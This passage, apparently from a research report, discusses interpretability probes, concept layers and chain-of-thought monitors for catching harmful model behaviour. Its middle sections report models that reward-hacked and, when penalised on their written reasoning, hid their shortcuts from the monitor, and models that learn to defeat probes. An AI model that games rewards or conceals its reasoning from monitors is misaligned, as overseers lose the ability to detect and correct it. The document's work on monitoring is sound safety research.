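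Madsen and colleagues object that a probe fitted after the model is trained shows only that information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. Guide Labs adds in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the combined effect of two simultaneous edits to an ordinary model may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

These objections matter most when a probe is used to change what a model does, which several of the probes discussed earlier failed to do. A guardrail that only blocks messages needs to identify harmful text correctly, and it may be able to do that with information the model never uses.

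The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. In tests across a thousandfold range of training compute, Madsen and colleagues found that the layer reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Models trained with more compute also predicted the concepts more accurately, and more of their output depended on those concepts. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Because the models differ in training compute, that comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the concept layer caused. The scaling tests are better evidence of the layer's effect on performance, but they compare models with and without the layer, so they don't show whether it detects harm better than a probe.

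The exact sum also covers only the last step of the computation, so it shows which concepts raised the score of "arsenic" but not how the earlier layers arrived at them. Some of the score may come from the part with no names. The labels also describe the subject of a text, so a concept such as "deception" might respond to a novel about a swindler but not to a model deceiving its user.

A forum post about the model *Steerling-8B* objects that training concepts to match labels is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", an informal name for training a model on the output of the tools used to inspect it. The post warns that the model could look interpretable while the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions. This concern is reasonable because a good match with the labels is weaker evidence once the model has been trained to produce it. But the concept layer is a shaping head,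 and its loss falls when the model represents toxic text as toxic, so it doesn't create the incentive to hide toxicity that a penalising monitor creates.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can check that reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI report that this can catch reward hacking far better than checking only the model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o was an effective monitor even though it was weaker than the model it watched. A developer may then be tempted to penalise the model for the bad intentions that the monitor finds.

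*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

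According to the company's safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61% measures how often the reasoning used words related to hacking, and signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same period. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

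In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, hacking-related wording stayed at roughly the same level. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, and not that the model simply stopped mentioning hacks as training went on. Still, the evidence comes from Google's later analysis of one small run that was not part of any production model.

The result concerns written reasoning and may not hold for activations. Any shortcut a model takes requires some computation in its activations, even if the model doesn't write about it. A probe may therefore be harder to evade, but training against one still isn't safe, because models trained this way have learned to defeat probes.

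Written reasoning may also become harder to monitor even if training doesn't penalize it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining improved the models' ability to reason without writing, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write. The team calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Probes would then become more important, which is a reason to keep their scores out of the model's reward.

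Even if the monitor's scores are left out of the reward, a developer may still end up selecting for a model that is hard to monitor, though much less strongly than thousands of training updates would. If the developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, that version may be the best behaved or the hardest to read. A second probe that plays no part in the choice can help to show which.

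### Refitting a probe when the model changes

Keeping a probe separate also has a drawback, because the probe stays the same when the model changes. After Shire and Kim's model updates, the probe mostly needed only a new threshold. Other changes may require retraining the probe on activations from the new model.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by an average of 4 units along a probe's direction, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then 0.998. If an update turns the direction that separates the two groups by 60 degrees, the difference along the old direction falls to 4 × cos 60° = 2 units, and the AUC falls to 0.92. Changing the threshold can't raise the AUC, but refitting the probe could restore it to 0.998, because the model still separates the groups as well as before.

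Some indirect evidence suggests that post-training changes what a probe can detect in a model. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) describes linear probes that identify nouns, verbs and adjectives at nine layers of a model. Post-training generally made this information easier to detect, especially in the later layers. However, the study concerns grammar and doesn't show whether a probe fitted before post-training would have failed afterwards.

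Refitting the probe should take little work, given that the Gemini probes needed only a few thousand labelled prompts. The developer mainly has to notice when refitting is needed, which requires stored examples of both harmful and harmless prompts. Harmless prompts alone can reveal a rise in false alarms but not in missed attacks. A developer who publishes the weights also can't refit the probe for every customer who fine-tunes the model.

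A blocked head avoids the problem during training because it keeps learning as the model changes. A shaping head does too, and also trains the model to keep the information readable. But if a later stage of training leaves out the head's loss, the model can change in ways that make either head less accurate, so developers have to test the head after each update, as they would a probe.
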